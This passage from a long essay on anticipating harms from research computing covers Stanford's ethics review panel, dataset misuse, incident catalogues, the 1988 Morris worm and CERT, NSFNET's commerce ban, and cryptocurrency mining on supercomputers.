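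In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, 6 for large grants and 35 for smaller "seed" grants. It sent back all 6 large-grant proposals and 10 of the seed proposals, 3 of them more than once. It eventually supported all 41, although at least one panellist had wanted to veto several.

One seed project was a sensor to measure stress at work. The applicants knew that oppressive employers or governments might use it to watch people, but offered only to take privacy seriously. The panel asked what they would build in to prevent this. After further discussion, the applicants agreed to explain the sensor's privacy protections, and why they mattered, in every paper from the project. That might influence other engineers, but it would not stop an employer who wanted a version without the protections.

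### What outside readers added

On 26 of the 35 seed projects, panellists raised an ethical issue that the applicants had not mentioned. The panel passed 18 of those 26 projects without asking for a reply, so most of these applicants were free to ignore the new issue.

Ten of the 35 statements discussed dual use, and panellists raised new dual-use concerns on eight projects. Applicants working alone had therefore left out much of the misuse that a couple of colleagues could think of. The most common new concern was harm to particular groups, which panellists raised on 11 projects.

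Ethics experts who review European Union grants also find more issues than applicants do. Buljan, Pina and Marušić (2021), in *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020*, studied 4,936 proposals that experts had cleared on conditions. Applicants had listed about 8,000 ethics issues and the experts about 18,300. The gap was widest in physical sciences and engineering, where experts found more than three times as many issues as applicants. The difference across all applicants is smaller than these figures suggest, because the study left out proposals that experts had cleared unconditionally.

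Applicants may also concentrate on small risks. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) describes an experiment in which nanoscience researchers had to list the environmental, health and social risks of their projects when they applied for a grant. Most wrote about relatively minor risks such as laboratory safety.

Stanford HAI (2024) told NSF in a comment on research ethics that the ESR had reviewed over 160 proposals by November 2024. Bias came up in 80% of HAI's projects, "motivated misuse" (deliberate misuse by someone with a reason to do harm) in 61%, worsening social inequities in 60%, threats to privacy in 45%, and harm from the tool's errors in 34%.

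Misuse seems to have become a more common concern, since dual use came up on at most 18 of the 35 seed projects (51%) in the first year. But the categories differ, and the ESR had also added a list of common issues to its instructions. The list can prompt researchers to notice risks. In one project, researchers planned software to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic, and an example in the instructions led them to realise that someone could use it to develop poisons. They promised to publicise the intended uses and monitor how people used the tool. The panel wanted them to do more, and when the researchers found existing guidance inadequate, the ESR began developing its own framework for the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

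The Stanford and EU figures count risks that people discussed, not harms that occurred. A panel that raises twice as many issues may therefore be more worried rather than better at foreseeing harm. Bernstein and colleagues wrote that the review would help people foresee more risks but "will not be an oracle".

### Whether the research changed

Foresight is of little use if nobody acts on it. Of the 35 lead researchers on the seed projects, 23 answered a survey, and 58% of them said the ESR had influenced their research design. All respondents were willing to go through the review again, but 37% of those whose proposals the panel had not sent back would do so only if HAI required it.

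Interviews about 15 of the projects gave a weaker result. Only four interviewees could name something specific they had changed. One, an engineer studying well-being in buildings, was considering making privacy the main subject of the research. Six others were too early in their projects to say, but expected the review to have some effect. Another had already collected the data that the panel was worried about. Bernstein and colleagues also had no measure of participants' views on ethics beforehand, and a few participants had chosen the grant programme partly because of the review.

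The concessions researchers make to reviewers may not last. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) traced 446 papers that were rejected or withdrawn after a reviewer raised an ethical concern. The papers had been submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference that publishes rejected papers along with their reviews. When compared with a later public version, 217 papers showed no visible change in response to the concern, and 153 had mainly changed in wording. Only the remaining 76, or 17%, had different methods or procedures.

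Nishi and colleagues also read the full review history in 25 cases. Authors often made partial concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after rejection. The study may understate the effect of ethics flags because it could not follow projects that authors had abandoned.

Unlike a conference, the ESR reaches most researchers before they have collected their data and can delay their funding. But it loses that leverage once HAI releases the grant. Bernstein and colleagues knew this and were arranging for HAI to ask researchers to include a short update on ethical issues in their annual reports.

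### Three datasets after publication

An update from the researchers would still not cover what other people do with the results. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021), Peng, Mathur and Narayanan traced what other people did with three image datasets. Narayanan based the proposals for NAIRR on this study.

Labeled Faces in the Wild, released in 2007, contains news photographs for testing face recognition software. MS-Celeb-1M, which Microsoft researchers released in 2016, contains about 10 million images. Many of the people in it were fairly ordinary citizens, although it supposedly showed celebrities. DukeMTMC, also from 2016, contains video from Duke University's campus for testing software that tracks people across cameras. Peng and colleagues chose Labeled Faces in the Wild because it was the most cited of 54 datasets of faces and people, and the other two because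 they were the most cited of those their creators had withdrawn.

They listed the datasets and models that others had built from these three, collected the papers that cited any of them, and sampled 946 of those papers. One author then read the sample to find out which data each paper had used. The counts are lower bounds because the list of derived datasets was incomplete, and most of the analysis does not cover use outside published research.

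Of the 41 derivatives they examined, 21 enabled an application that raised new ethical concerns. One group cropped the Duke video into pictures of individual people, to test whether software could recognise the same person on another camera. Software could apparently do all the cropping, so this took far less work than filming and labelling people from scratch. Researchers later used the cropped version much more than the original. During the COVID-19 pandemic, another group added masks to Labeled Faces in the Wild to improve recognition of people with covered faces. Critics objected that some people cover their faces to avoid being recognised.

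Pretrained models, which others can use as they are or adapt to a new task, spread the data in a less visible form. Microsoft had released MS-Celeb-1M for non-commercial research only. Peng and colleagues found 21 projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code, that offered models trained on it. Three carried the same restriction, and 18 had licences that allowed commercial use. It was unclear whether a licence on images also covered a model trained on them. In online discussions, some developers assumed it did not, "because it would be extremely inconvenient" otherwise. Peng and colleagues describe this part of their evidence as tentative.

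Peng and colleagues are often persuasive that creators lose control of their datasets, but they offer less evidence about what creators foresaw. Microsoft must have foreseen commercial use of its dataset, because it prohibited it. The creators of DukeMTMC named "sports, security, or surveillance" as applications when they released it, so they had at least considered the general use that caused a scandal in 2019. That year, researchers and journalists reported that companies tied to mass surveillance were using both datasets. The creators may not have imagined those particular companies. Peng and colleagues did not ask the creators what they had expected, so their conclusion that harms are hard to anticipate when a dataset is new is partly an inference from what happened later.

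Labeled Faces in the Wild supports that conclusion better. In 2007 its creators praised its diversity, because earlier collections mostly contained pictures taken in laboratories. Face recognition software was then too poor for most practical uses. As it improved, companies began advertising their scores on the dataset, and critics showed that such software often worked less well for some demographic groups. By 2019 the standard of diversity had changed too, and the dataset's website gained a warning that the same images included too few people from many groups to show that a product was fit for sale.

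The creators of MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC withdrew them in April 2019, but the original MS-Celeb-1M remained available through a file-sharing site, and parts of DukeMTMC survived in derived datasets that nobody had withdrawn. In 2020 researchers still used MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives 54 times in the sampled papers, and DukeMTMC or its derivatives 73 times. All but one of the DukeMTMC uses came through derivatives. Peng and colleagues sampled a fifth of the papers they had collected, so the full numbers would be about 270 and 365.

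Some users may not have known there was an ethical problem. Microsoft told a newspaper that it had taken MS-Celeb-1M down "because the research challenge is over". A creator of DukeMTMC apologised for breaking the university's rules on research with human subjects, but not through any official channel. Neither clearly told users to stop using the data.

Use of MS-Celeb-1M may have declined later. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) compares two counts of GitHub projects using the dataset: 21 in an earlier count of use after its withdrawal, and four in December 2022. The decline may be smaller than these counts suggest, because the later one came from web searches for the dataset's name, which would miss a project that used the images without naming the dataset.

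### Stewardship of a dataset

Peng and colleagues proposed long-term stewardship as a remedy, which Narayanan later recommended to NAIRR. They divided the work among creators, users, conference committees and other researchers. Their principle was that a person can be well placed to reduce a harm without being to blame for it.

Creators would write licences that say whether the terms cover trained models, keep looking for misuse, and change the terms or restrict access when they find it. If they withdrew a dataset, they would explain why wherever copies or derivatives remained available. Better documentation alone would not be enough. *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), which proposes a standard document for each dataset, acknowledges that creators generally cannot anticipate every possible use or misuse.

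Peng and colleagues had a good answer to this problem for derivatives. Creators could approve certain kinds in advance and require people to ask permission to make any other kind. They would then only need to list acceptable derivatives rather than every dangerous one. They would also learn of unexpected proposals before publication, at least from people who obeyed the licence.

Conference committees could require authors to say which datasets they used and to check whether the creators had withdrawn them. This was difficult at the time. Peng and colleagues examined how 38 datasets were managed and found that none had a permanent identifier. In 42 of 446 citations, they could not tell which dataset the authors meant.

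Dataset creators told Peng and colleagues that the research community already undervalued datasets and that more duties might discourage people from making them. The proposals also rely on users' good will. Peng and colleagues explicitly left out malicious users, who would not ask permission or read a notice of withdrawal.

### Comparing predictions with incidents

A direct test of foresight would compare the harms people predicted with the harms that happened. The most useful measure is the hit rate, the share of actual harms that someone had predicted. The share of predictions that came true is also useful, because a panel could get a perfect hit rate by predicting everything.

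Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, made a broad comparison of this kind. They collected the risks that developers mentioned in "model cards", the descriptions that accompany models on Hugging Face, and the risks in a repository of academic work. They compared both with 869 cases in the AI Incident Database, which draws on news reports, and sorted everything into the same categories. Some of the largest differences concerned harms that depend on what people do with a system:

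| Category | Share of developers' risks | Share of researchers' risks | Share of recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Overreliance and loss of human control | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Bias and technical failure together made up about 80% of the risks developers mentioned, but half of the incidents. Developers neglected malicious use, but many had given little thought to risk of any kind. About 85% of the cards' risk sections contained nothing substantive, usually because the developer hadn't filled in the standard template.

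These percentages show how common each category is, not how many incidents researchers predicted. If 17% of researchers' risks and 22% of incidents involve malicious use, researchers might have predicted all of those incidents or none of them. The categories are also broad, and many entries are vague. One developer warned that a video model "outputs realistic faces", which is too general to guide a precaution because it could describe a fraud, a political fake or a harmless film. The record of incidents is also incomplete, because newspapers report a sudden fraud more readily than a gradual loss of jobs.

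Researchers can also use recorded incidents to test safeguards. In *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected publicly reported failures of language model applications and checked whether current filters and moderation systems would have prevented them. They found a significant gap in protection. This is evidence about prevention, but the same incidents could also be used to test predictions.

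Language models can now help people write longer lists of risks. *RiskLens* (2026), a paper on matching past incidents to new products, describes several such tools. AHA! generates examples of how a system's failures could affect different people. ExploreGen suggests possible uses and grades them by the risk categories in the EU's AI Act. Farsight finds reports of incidents that resemble what a developer is building, then suggests further uses and harms for the developer to edit.

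Tools like these could have prompted some of the ESR's applicants to mention issues that the panel had to raise itself. But it is difficult to test how many of the suggested harms later occur, because a language model's training data may include reports of the incidents it appears to predict. A fair test would use a model whose training data ended before the incidents began.

### A study that would measure foresight

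None of the studies by Bernstein and colleagues, Buljan and colleagues, and Rao and colleagues measured what share of later harms a review would catch. An operator that hosts a model can more simply compare the misuse it expected with the misuse it observed, as OpenAI did. For research projects, the ESR already has half of what a proper study needs, in the form of over 160 proposals with written predictions from applicants and panellists.

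The other half is a record of what happened. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* still requires an ESR statement, as well as a report thirty days after each project ends, covering findings, impact, future plans and publications. HAI could add a question about whether the predicted risks had appeared, but many harms would take longer to appear. Investigators would have to return after perhaps five years and trace each project's papers, data and models, much as Peng and colleagues did. They should do this without having seen the predictions, so that they do not look only for the predicted harms.

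Other judges would then decide whether each harm matched a prediction specific enough to have guided a precaution. They would also need to allow for luck. The ESR's reviews raised motivated misuse in 61% of projects, so a panel that assigned the same number of warnings at random would, on average, have warned about 61% of the projects that someone later misused. The judges could measure the effect of luck by also assessing some predictions written for a different project. If those match the harms nearly as often as the project's own predictions do, the panel has shown little foresight about individual projects.

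Stanford's records alone would probably include too few harms to measure how well the panel predicts them. If the 160 projects led to eight documented harms and the panel had predicted six, its hit rate would be 75%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 35% to 97%. For a more precise estimate, several universities or a large funder such as the EU would have to pool their cases.

Successful reviews are also hard to assess, because if a panel predicts a harm and the researchers change their design to avoid it, the prediction looks like a false alarm. Assigning projects to review at random would help, but it would mean withholding serious warnings from some researchers. Testing panels on past projects might be better. Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019), in *Why research ethics should add retrospective review*, argue that reviewing research before it starts is insufficient and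 should be complemented by retrospective review. To test foresight, a new panel could read proposals from before 2020 that no such panel had reviewed, with names removed and harmless projects mixed in with harmful ones. The panel's advice could not have altered what those projects did, and the results would be available in months. The organisers would have to choose obscure cases, because panellists might recognise famous ones.

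## The early Internet: a runaway program and a ban on commerce

Stanford's panels have too few documented harms to test their predictions against, but the early Internet left a better record of one harm. In November 1988, a program disrupted much of the network. Several institutions investigated it, and researchers had already published warnings about some of the weaknesses it used. The early Internet also provides an example of the opposite error, because the rules of its publicly funded backbone excluded most commercial traffic, which later became the Internet's main business.

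The Internet of 1988 was more loosely organised than a supercomputer or a cloud. It joined over 500 networks and 60,000 computers, according to *Computer Security* (1989), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress. Each site ran its own shared machines and each network had its own operator, but no organisation managed the whole.

### A program that copied itself too often

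Robert Tappan Morris was a first-year doctoral student in computer science at Cornell University. In October 1988 he began writing a worm, a program that spreads from one computer to another without anyone's help. He wanted to demonstrate the poor state of network security, according to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit appeals court's ruling in his case. On 2 November he released the worm from a machine at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to hide that it came from Cornell.

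The worm entered computers through errors in two common programs, one for mail and one for looking up other users. It also guessed passwords and exploited a feature that let people move between "trusted" computers without typing one. Its copies did the damage by piling up on each machine until it slowed down or crashed. The worm did not destroy or alter files.

Morris had tried to prevent this. The worm checked each computer for an existing copy and normally did not install another if it found one. But administrators could have protected their machines by making them always report a copy, so Morris programmed the worm to copy itself anyway one time in seven. The court found that he had underestimated how often the worm would make this check. *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991), an analysis by a computer scientist at Purdue University, describes a slightly different rule, under which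 one worm in seven never checked for others and so never shut down because of them.

On either account, about one in seven copies that entered already infected machines would last, so the total kept growing as long as a typical copy reached more than seven such machines. One computer in the University of Chicago's physics department logged over 225 break-in attempts in one night. If all of them had succeeded, about 32 copies would have stayed. Morris had counted on people clearing the copies by restarting their machines every week or two, but at this rate a machine could fail within hours.

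### How many machines, and at what cost

Newspapers reported that the worm had infected 6,000 computers. GAO traced the figure to an estimate that 10% of MIT's machines were infected, which someone had extrapolated to all 60,000 computers on the Internet. Other sites had different proportions of vulnerable machines, so the extrapolation was unreliable. A Harvard researcher who questioned users over the network put the number between 1,000 and 3,000. Spafford's figure of less than 5% of machines also implies fewer than 3,000.

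Cornell held its own inquiry, which the university's newspaper summarised in an article that comer (1989) reposted online as *a nice summary of the Cornell report*. The inquiry could not confirm the figure of 6,000 but concluded that the number was "surely in the thousands". No official count exists, partly because no organisation was responsible for making one.

The cost is even less certain. The Harvard researcher estimated between $100,000 and $10 million. NASA's Ames Research Center reported losses of $72,500 and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory $100,000, mostly in staff time. If these figures are right, the low end of his range is too low. An association of computer security companies estimated $96 million, which is $16,000 per machine even if 6,000 were infected. Cornell's inquiry called that estimate "grossly exaggerated" and "self-serving".

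An advance analysis would need these numbers for *h* in the formula for expected harm. If investigators could not settle the damage to within a factor of ten afterward, an analyst in October 1988 could hardly have estimated it more precisely.

### Known weaknesses and no one in charge

Most of the worm's techniques were already known. Researchers at Xerox had built useful worms and described them in 1982. In 1984, Fred Grampp and Robert H. Morris had written about simple passwords, many of which an intruder could guess from the account's own details. Morris, the worm author's father, was chief scientist of the government's National Computer Security Center by 1988. Intruders had often used the trusted-computer feature, but Spafford says that people kept it because it was so convenient. Experienced programmers also knew the type of error that let the worm in through the user lookup program.

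Site managers had therefore foreseen some of these dangers, or could easily have read about them, and had accepted them. Many managed computers part-time alongside their own research, and tighter security would have taken time and annoyed their colleagues. Yet the scale of the break-ins surprised almost everyone, according to Spafford. The individual weaknesses are examples of dangers that people foresee but fail to prevent. People seem to have misjudged the risk of a rapid spread across the whole network, or never to have considered it.

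It is hard to say which, because nobody was responsible for the Internet as a whole. A site manager might reasonably have decided that a weak password endangered only one site. Only someone concerned with the whole network would have asked what would happen if thousands of sites did the same.

Screening users would not have helped much. Morris had legitimate accounts, and his department had given him its written policy against computer abuse. He told nobody at Cornell what he was writing. The same inquiry found that universities and software companies had no settled view on whether people should report security flaws, since a report might also help intruders. It did not blame Morris for keeping quiet about the flaws he found.

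### Two days of improvised repair

Users discovered the worm when their machines became slow. At Purdue, Spafford at first suspected a hardware fault. He could not read a warning about the worm because the computers were too overloaded to show his mail.

Morris contacted a friend at Harvard, who posted an anonymous warning at 3:34 the next morning with brief instructions for stopping the worm. The message took about 26 hours to reach MIT, according to the chronology in the Department of Defense's *Summary Report of the Executive After Action Assessment Team* (1988). By then programmers at Berkeley, MIT and Purdue had worked out most of the solution themselves. They duplicated one another's work and at least once failed to share a crucial fact. People at Berkeley and MIT knew that repairing the mail program was not enough, but Purdue learned this twelve hours later, when its repaired machines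 were reinfected. Many sites had disconnected themselves for safety, which also cut them off from the repairs.

Even so, most sites had removed the worm within two days. Over 75 researchers and officials met on 8 November and credited an "old boy network" of computer scientists. The network had worked because the scientists knew each other and the worm did no permanent harm. GAO's experts said that a few changes could have made the worm erase files, or alter them unnoticed for weeks.

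The broad wording of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 allowed the courts to punish Morris. GAO had doubted that the Act covered a case like his, since Congress had not written it with worms in mind. The Second Circuit held that prosecutors had to prove only that Morris meant to enter the computers without permission, not that he meant to do damage. He received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

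### A team that does not need to predict

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) had created Arpanet, the Internet's first network. Six days after the attack, two DARPA scientists, William Scherlis and Stephen Squires, proposed a permanent response team in a confidential memo, according to Communications of the ACM's *Computer Security*. Claims Journal (2015) reports that on 14 November DARPA's deputy director for research ran into the head of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, and the two agreed to base the team there. DARPA announced the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) on 6 December, and the team received its first emergency call that night.

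CERT began with five people in Pittsburgh and over 100 outside specialists who had agreed to help when a problem arose in their field. Anyone who found a flaw or an intrusion could report it to CERT. The staff would find someone who understood the software, work with its maker on a repair, and tell users what to install. They would also keep lists of whom to call at each site and company, so that nobody had to look up telephone numbers during an attack.

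CERT could make these preparations without knowing what the next attack would be, because they would serve equally well for a worm, a stolen password or a flaw in a program that did not yet exist. In announcing the team, DARPA (1988) reasoned that the Internet had too many kinds of machines and software for any single organisation to keep the necessary experts on its staff, so the solutions had to come from "an organized community response". An incident response team is a form of ex post response that an institution must set up and pay for beforehand. It also gives people somewhere to send a warning, which Morris and others who knew of flaws had lacked.

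Within months, GAO identified several limits of this mechanism. CERT had no authority. It could recommend a repair, but the software company had to produce it and each site had to install it. One large vendor said it needed about 12 versions of every repair for its different machines, and that sending a repair to thousands of customers could cost millions of dollars. More than a month after the worm, several vendors had reportedly not fixed the flaws it used.

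Announcing a repair can also help intruders, because it reveals the flaw. In October 1988 Berkeley sent out a repair for a flaw in a file transfer program. In November and December intruders used that flaw to enter machines at several sites, including Lawrence Livermore and the Mitre Corporation. Mitre had repaired many of its computers but missed the one the intruders entered. Livermore was still waiting for a repair from one of its vendors.

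GAO wanted a group of federal agencies to set security policy for the whole Internet. Spafford had heard that CERT would serve only Arpanet and a military network and that other networks would have to form their own teams, and he worried that these teams might become rivals. DARPA's announcement promised help to research users of the whole Internet, but other teams did appear. In 1990 they formed an association called FIRST, which later grew to over 300 members in 68 countries. Scherlis thought having many teams was better than having one large team because "nobody would trust that team sufficiently". Research computing centres also run their own incident teams.

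### The model in 2025 and 2026

The original team, now the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), gradually turned from emergencies towards research and the handling of newly discovered flaws. From 2020 people reported flaws through VINCE, a website that CERT/CC hosted and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) paid for. Reporters could stay anonymous, according to CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*. On 17 September 2026 CISA replaced VINCE with a system it hosts and manages itself, according to French's *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2026). CERT/CC still publishes warnings, such as November's *Multiple vendors vulnerable to Unicode Normalization Collision on macOS (APFS)* (2026), about a flaw in how several companies' products handle file names on Apple computers.

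The model has also lasted abroad. In July 2026, the US National Security Agency, CISA, Japan's coordination centre and the Dutch national cyber centre published joint advice on working with people who report flaws (NSA, 2026).

But a standing team needs money every year, including years when nothing dramatic happens. In 2025 a related service, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, nearly lost its funding. The catalogue gives each publicly known flaw a number so that people can tell they are discussing the same one. The non-profit MITRE runs it under a contract with CISA, and that contract was about to lapse. After an outcry CISA extended the contract by 11 months, The Record reported, and several members of the programme's board started a foundation to seek money from more than one source. CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026)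 reports that a new contract has since removed the expiry date that caused the alarm.

A newer problem is that threats driven by AI are outpacing the traditional ways of managing flaws, as Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek argue in *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*. The US government has responded with Gold Eagle, a programme that uses AI to help coordinate the work. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts say that officials promised too much, but that the programme could help organisations decide what to repair first. Faster coordination does not remove the delay that GAO described in 1989, when sites had not installed repairs that already existed.

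### The rule against commerce

The worm led to new rules as well as a new team. In February 1989 the Internet Activities Board, a group of technical experts, issued a statement of ethics condemning anyone who purposely sought unauthorised access, disrupted the network, wasted its resources, destroyed the integrity of data or compromised users' privacy. These are all kinds of damage. NSF instead sorted traffic by purpose in the policy for its own part of the Internet.

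NSF had paid since 1986 for NSFNET, a backbone that linked its supercomputing centres and, through regional networks, about 290 campuses by September 1988. Under the acceptable use policy of June 1992, the backbone was for open research and education at American institutions, and the research arms of companies could use it for open scholarly work. The policy's general principle ended, "Use for other purposes is not acceptable." Companies could announce new products for researchers but could not advertise, and the policy barred most for-profit activity and extensive use for private business.

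An interim version from around 1990 had been more tentative. It stated that it was not meant to list every acceptable use, and it left doubtful cases, including research at for-profit companies, to NSF's project office. Its drafters recognized that a complete list was impractical, but they assumed that commerce would remain the exception. Most official plans rested on the same assumption. In 1989, GAO expected the Internet to grow into a "National Research Network", a faster system for the same community of scientists.

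The rule was hard to enforce. GAO had noted that the worm looked the same as legitimate traffic while travelling between computers, and a sales message looked much the same as a scholarly one. NSF relied mostly on the connected networks and their users to respect the policy. The policy applied only to the backbone, so a regional network could carry business traffic that did not cross the backbone.

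Companies soon found ways around the ban. In 1991 three commercial networks, PSINet, CERFnet and UUNET's AlterNet, set up the Commercial Internet Exchange to pass traffic to one another without using NSF's lines. Merit, the Michigan university consortium that ran the NSFNET backbone for NSF, had joined IBM and the telephone company MCI in founding a non-profit called Advanced Network and Services (ANS). A subsidiary of ANS began selling commercial service over the same lines that carried the research traffic. Competitors complained that ANS had an unfair advantage, and a House subcommittee held a hearing in March 1992.

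That October, Congress changed the law through the Scientific and Advanced-Technology Act. The act let NSF support networks used substantially for purposes other than research and education, if those uses would tend to improve the networks for research and education. Commerce, which had been something to keep off a scientific network, was now a possible benefit because more customers could pay for more capacity.

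The Act did not abolish the acceptable use policy. The policy lost its importance because NSF arranged for the regional networks to buy their connections from commercial carriers, and closed the backbone on 30 April 1995. The policy had applied only to the backbone, so it now covered little. That July, Mark Lottor's regular survey of the Internet found more computers with names ending in ".com" than in ".edu". Names are an imperfect measure of traffic, but businesses were clearly more than a marginal presence.

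### Was the rule a mistake?

In hindsight, NSF's list had forbidden the network's most important future use. An advance list of prohibited uses can therefore ban too much as well as too little. Zittrain's account of generativity predicts this kind of loss, but operators seldom see it. Livermore could add up the staff hours it lost to the worm, but nobody could measure what was lost when NSF's ban kept a business from starting.

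The best reply is that the ban suited its purpose. NSF had never called commerce harmful. Its budget was for science, and carrying companies' traffic for free would have diverted that money and undercut private carriers. The ban may even have helped commerce. *A Brief History of the Internet* (Leiner, Cerf and colleagues, 1997) says that NSF encouraged commercial traffic on local and regional networks but kept it off the backbone in order to stimulate private long-distance networks. Stephen Wolff, a co-author, had directed networking at NSF, so the paper draws on first-hand knowledge but may also reflect hindsight. The growth of PSINet and UUNET is consistent with the paper's account.

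This reply largely works as a defence of NSF in the 1980s. It is weaker for 1992, when commercial service was already running over the backbone's own lines and the written policy still treated most business use as unacceptable. The rule was meant to protect a subsidy, and it made less sense as companies became willing to pay. NSF's restriction did limited damage because it covered one backbone, companies could build others, and Congress could change the law within a few years. The same rule would have done much more damage if it had covered the entire Internet and no one had been able to revise it.

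The Internet Activities Board's list needed less revision because unauthorised access and disruption harm other users whether or not the person responsible is using the network for business. An operator that forbids a use for some other reason, such as a limited budget, could state that reason in the policy and set a date to check whether it still applies.

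## Cryptocurrency mining on research supercomputers and free cloud services

Publicly funded supercomputers still have a version of NSFNET's rule against private business, such as ACCESS's ban on financial gain. To break such a rule, a dishonest user once had to find a customer with a calculation to run, but cryptocurrency made that unnecessary.

Bitcoin, which began in 2009, has no bank to keep its accounts. Instead, computers around the world compete to add the next batch of payments to a public record, and the winner receives new coins. To win, a computer must find a number that gives a small enough result when combined with the batch in a fixed formula. The only practical method is to try one number after another, which is called mining. A miner's expected daily income is

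income = (*h* / *H*) × *N* × *P*

Here *h* is the number of tries per second the miner can make, *H* is the total for all miners, *N* is the number of new coins issued each day and *P* is the price of a coin. A miner using their own computer must subtract the cost of hardware and electricity. Someone mining on another person's computer pays for neither, so mining is profitable at almost any coin price above zero. Once people began trading bitcoin for money, every shared computer could be misused in a new way, even though the computers themselves had not changed.

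### A researcher's 78 bitcoins

One weekend, staff at an NSF-funded supercomputing centre noticed odd behaviour in a user's account, including an open connection to a site outside the United States. They cut the connection and checked whether someone had stolen the account. The user, who had permission to use the machine, told them his programs were part of his research.

The centre alerted NSF's other supercomputing centres, and one of them found that the same man had been mining bitcoin there from his home and office in another state. Both centres froze his accounts and those of his whole research group. His own institution then found that he had mined another currency, Litecoin, on its computers. The NSF Office of Inspector General's undated *Closeout Memorandum* puts the total at about 78 bitcoins.

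The computing time was worth over $150,000 and the coins between $8,000 and $10,000, according to the NSF Office of Inspector General's *OIG Semiannual Report* for March 2014. Each dollar of bitcoin therefore cost the public at least $15. Supercomputers are a wasteful way to mine because much of their price pays for fast connections between processors, which mining hardly uses. The waste did not affect the man who mined the coins, because he was not paying for the computing time.

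NSF suspended him from receiving funding from any federal agency. In September 2014 the NSF Office of Inspector General recommended a three-year ban, although it had too little evidence to establish criminal intent. He eventually agreed to an 18-month exclusion and 100 hours of community service. Robert Tappan Morris had been easier to punish because his worm entered computers he had no permission to use. This man had valid accounts, and investigators did not find enough evidence of unauthorised access to justify a prosecution.

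The government also took the coins. Their sale returned almost $820,000 to NSF, according to the NSF Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2018). That is more than five times the cost of the computing. It works out to about $10,500 a coin, compared with little more than $100 when he was caught. NSF made money only because the price of bitcoin happened to rise during the case, and the sale could not restore the computing time other researchers had lost.

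### What the general rule caught

The Inspector General concluded that no user at either centre was authorised to mine bitcoin. The centres did not need a rule that named it, though an operator could fairly say that nobody who wrote the early rules for research computers had heard of it.

If a centre had responded to this case by banning "bitcoin mining", the ban would not have covered Litecoin or Monero, a later currency better suited to ordinary processors. A general rule against private gain has an advantage over a specific list because it covers all three.

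Theft of computing time was a familiar danger, but no one could have described cryptocurrency mining in particular before cryptocurrency existed. Once coins had a market price, this misuse became easy to predict, since anyone who knew how mining worked could see that free computing was worth money. The Inspector General's reports do not mention whether staff at either centre had thought of it.

In 2021, seven years after NSF's Inspector General first published this case, Stanford's white paper named mining as a threat to a national research cloud. This shows that planners had learned from experience rather than predicted the misuse. By then every operator could foresee mining, and any that suffered from it had either misjudged the danger or failed to prevent it.

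The centres found the miner after noticing a suspicious connection. Like other broad categories, the rule gave them grounds to act but did not help with detection.

### The shutdowns of May 2020

In May 2020 intruders broke into research computers in Germany, Britain and elsewhere in Europe. Many reports, including ITPro's *Supercomputers across Europe taken down by crypto-mining malware*, blamed mining, but the evidence is mixed. EGI, a federation of research computing centres, had warned that a malicious group was using academic data centres to mine. SecurityWeek reported that EGI described two incidents that "may or may not be correlated". On 20 May EGI (2020) said that mining software had affected the targets "in some instances", but that there was no evidence so far that its own centres were among them.

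The best-known victim was ARCHER, Britain's national supercomputer, at the University of Edinburgh. The university said that reports of mining there were incorrect, according to The Block's *Academic super-computers targeted by malicious crypto miners* (2020). James Davenport, who led the response at the University of Bath, also doubted that mining was the motive and thought it might be camouflage. His *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers* (2026) gives a dated log of what happened there. ARCHER is therefore poor evidence of how common mining was, but it does show how disruptive an intrusion can be, since a centre has to close its machines before it knows what the intruder wanted.

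The attackers moved between centres with stolen credentials for SSH, the standard way to log in to a remote computer. To avoid typing passwords, a user can keep a private key on one machine and copy the matching public key to every other machine they use. The user can protect the private key with a passphrase but may leave it blank, and the administrators of the other machines can't tell. SSH also keeps a list of the machines each user has visited. An intruder who finds an unprotected key will often find this list beside it, and the list may include several supercomputers, because ambitious researchers get accounts on as many as they can. According to Davenport, a 2013 article had foreshadowed much of this, so people in the field had described the danger, but the centres did not prevent it.

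Warnings travelled slowly and indirectly. The supercomputing centre at Jülich told the German office of Cray, ARCHER's manufacturer, which told Cray's British office, which told ARCHER's operators. Bath had no incident plan for its supercomputer, Balena. Its first warning was an email forwarded late on 11 May with an uninformative subject line. Two days later Davenport discovered that a filter was treating the incident emails as spam. Some British centres shared what they knew only within a small working group, which left universities outside the group much worse off than Bath.

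One message that did get through described two files the intruders had left behind and gave each file's checksum, a short code that identifies its exact contents. According to the message, the checksums might differ elsewhere because the intruders may have built the files separately on each machine. Davenport told the team to ignore the checksums. One of the files was a program with an administrator's powers, hidden under the name ".fonts", which no honest user had reason to have. As with the rule against private gain, the broader description was more useful than the exact one, but in this case staff could search for what it described.

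Bath took Balena offline on 13 May and reopened it on 22 May without knowing how the intruders had gained administrator powers. In June 2026 Davenport said that people without access to classified information still did not know.

### The cost of locking everyone out

ARCHER reopened on 21 May and required both a key with a passphrase and a password, according to Duo's *Stolen credentials behind supercomputing attacks*. The Leibniz Supercomputing Centre in Germany cancelled every user's password and keys. Such resets work whatever the intruder wanted, and without anyone having to identify the stolen accounts.

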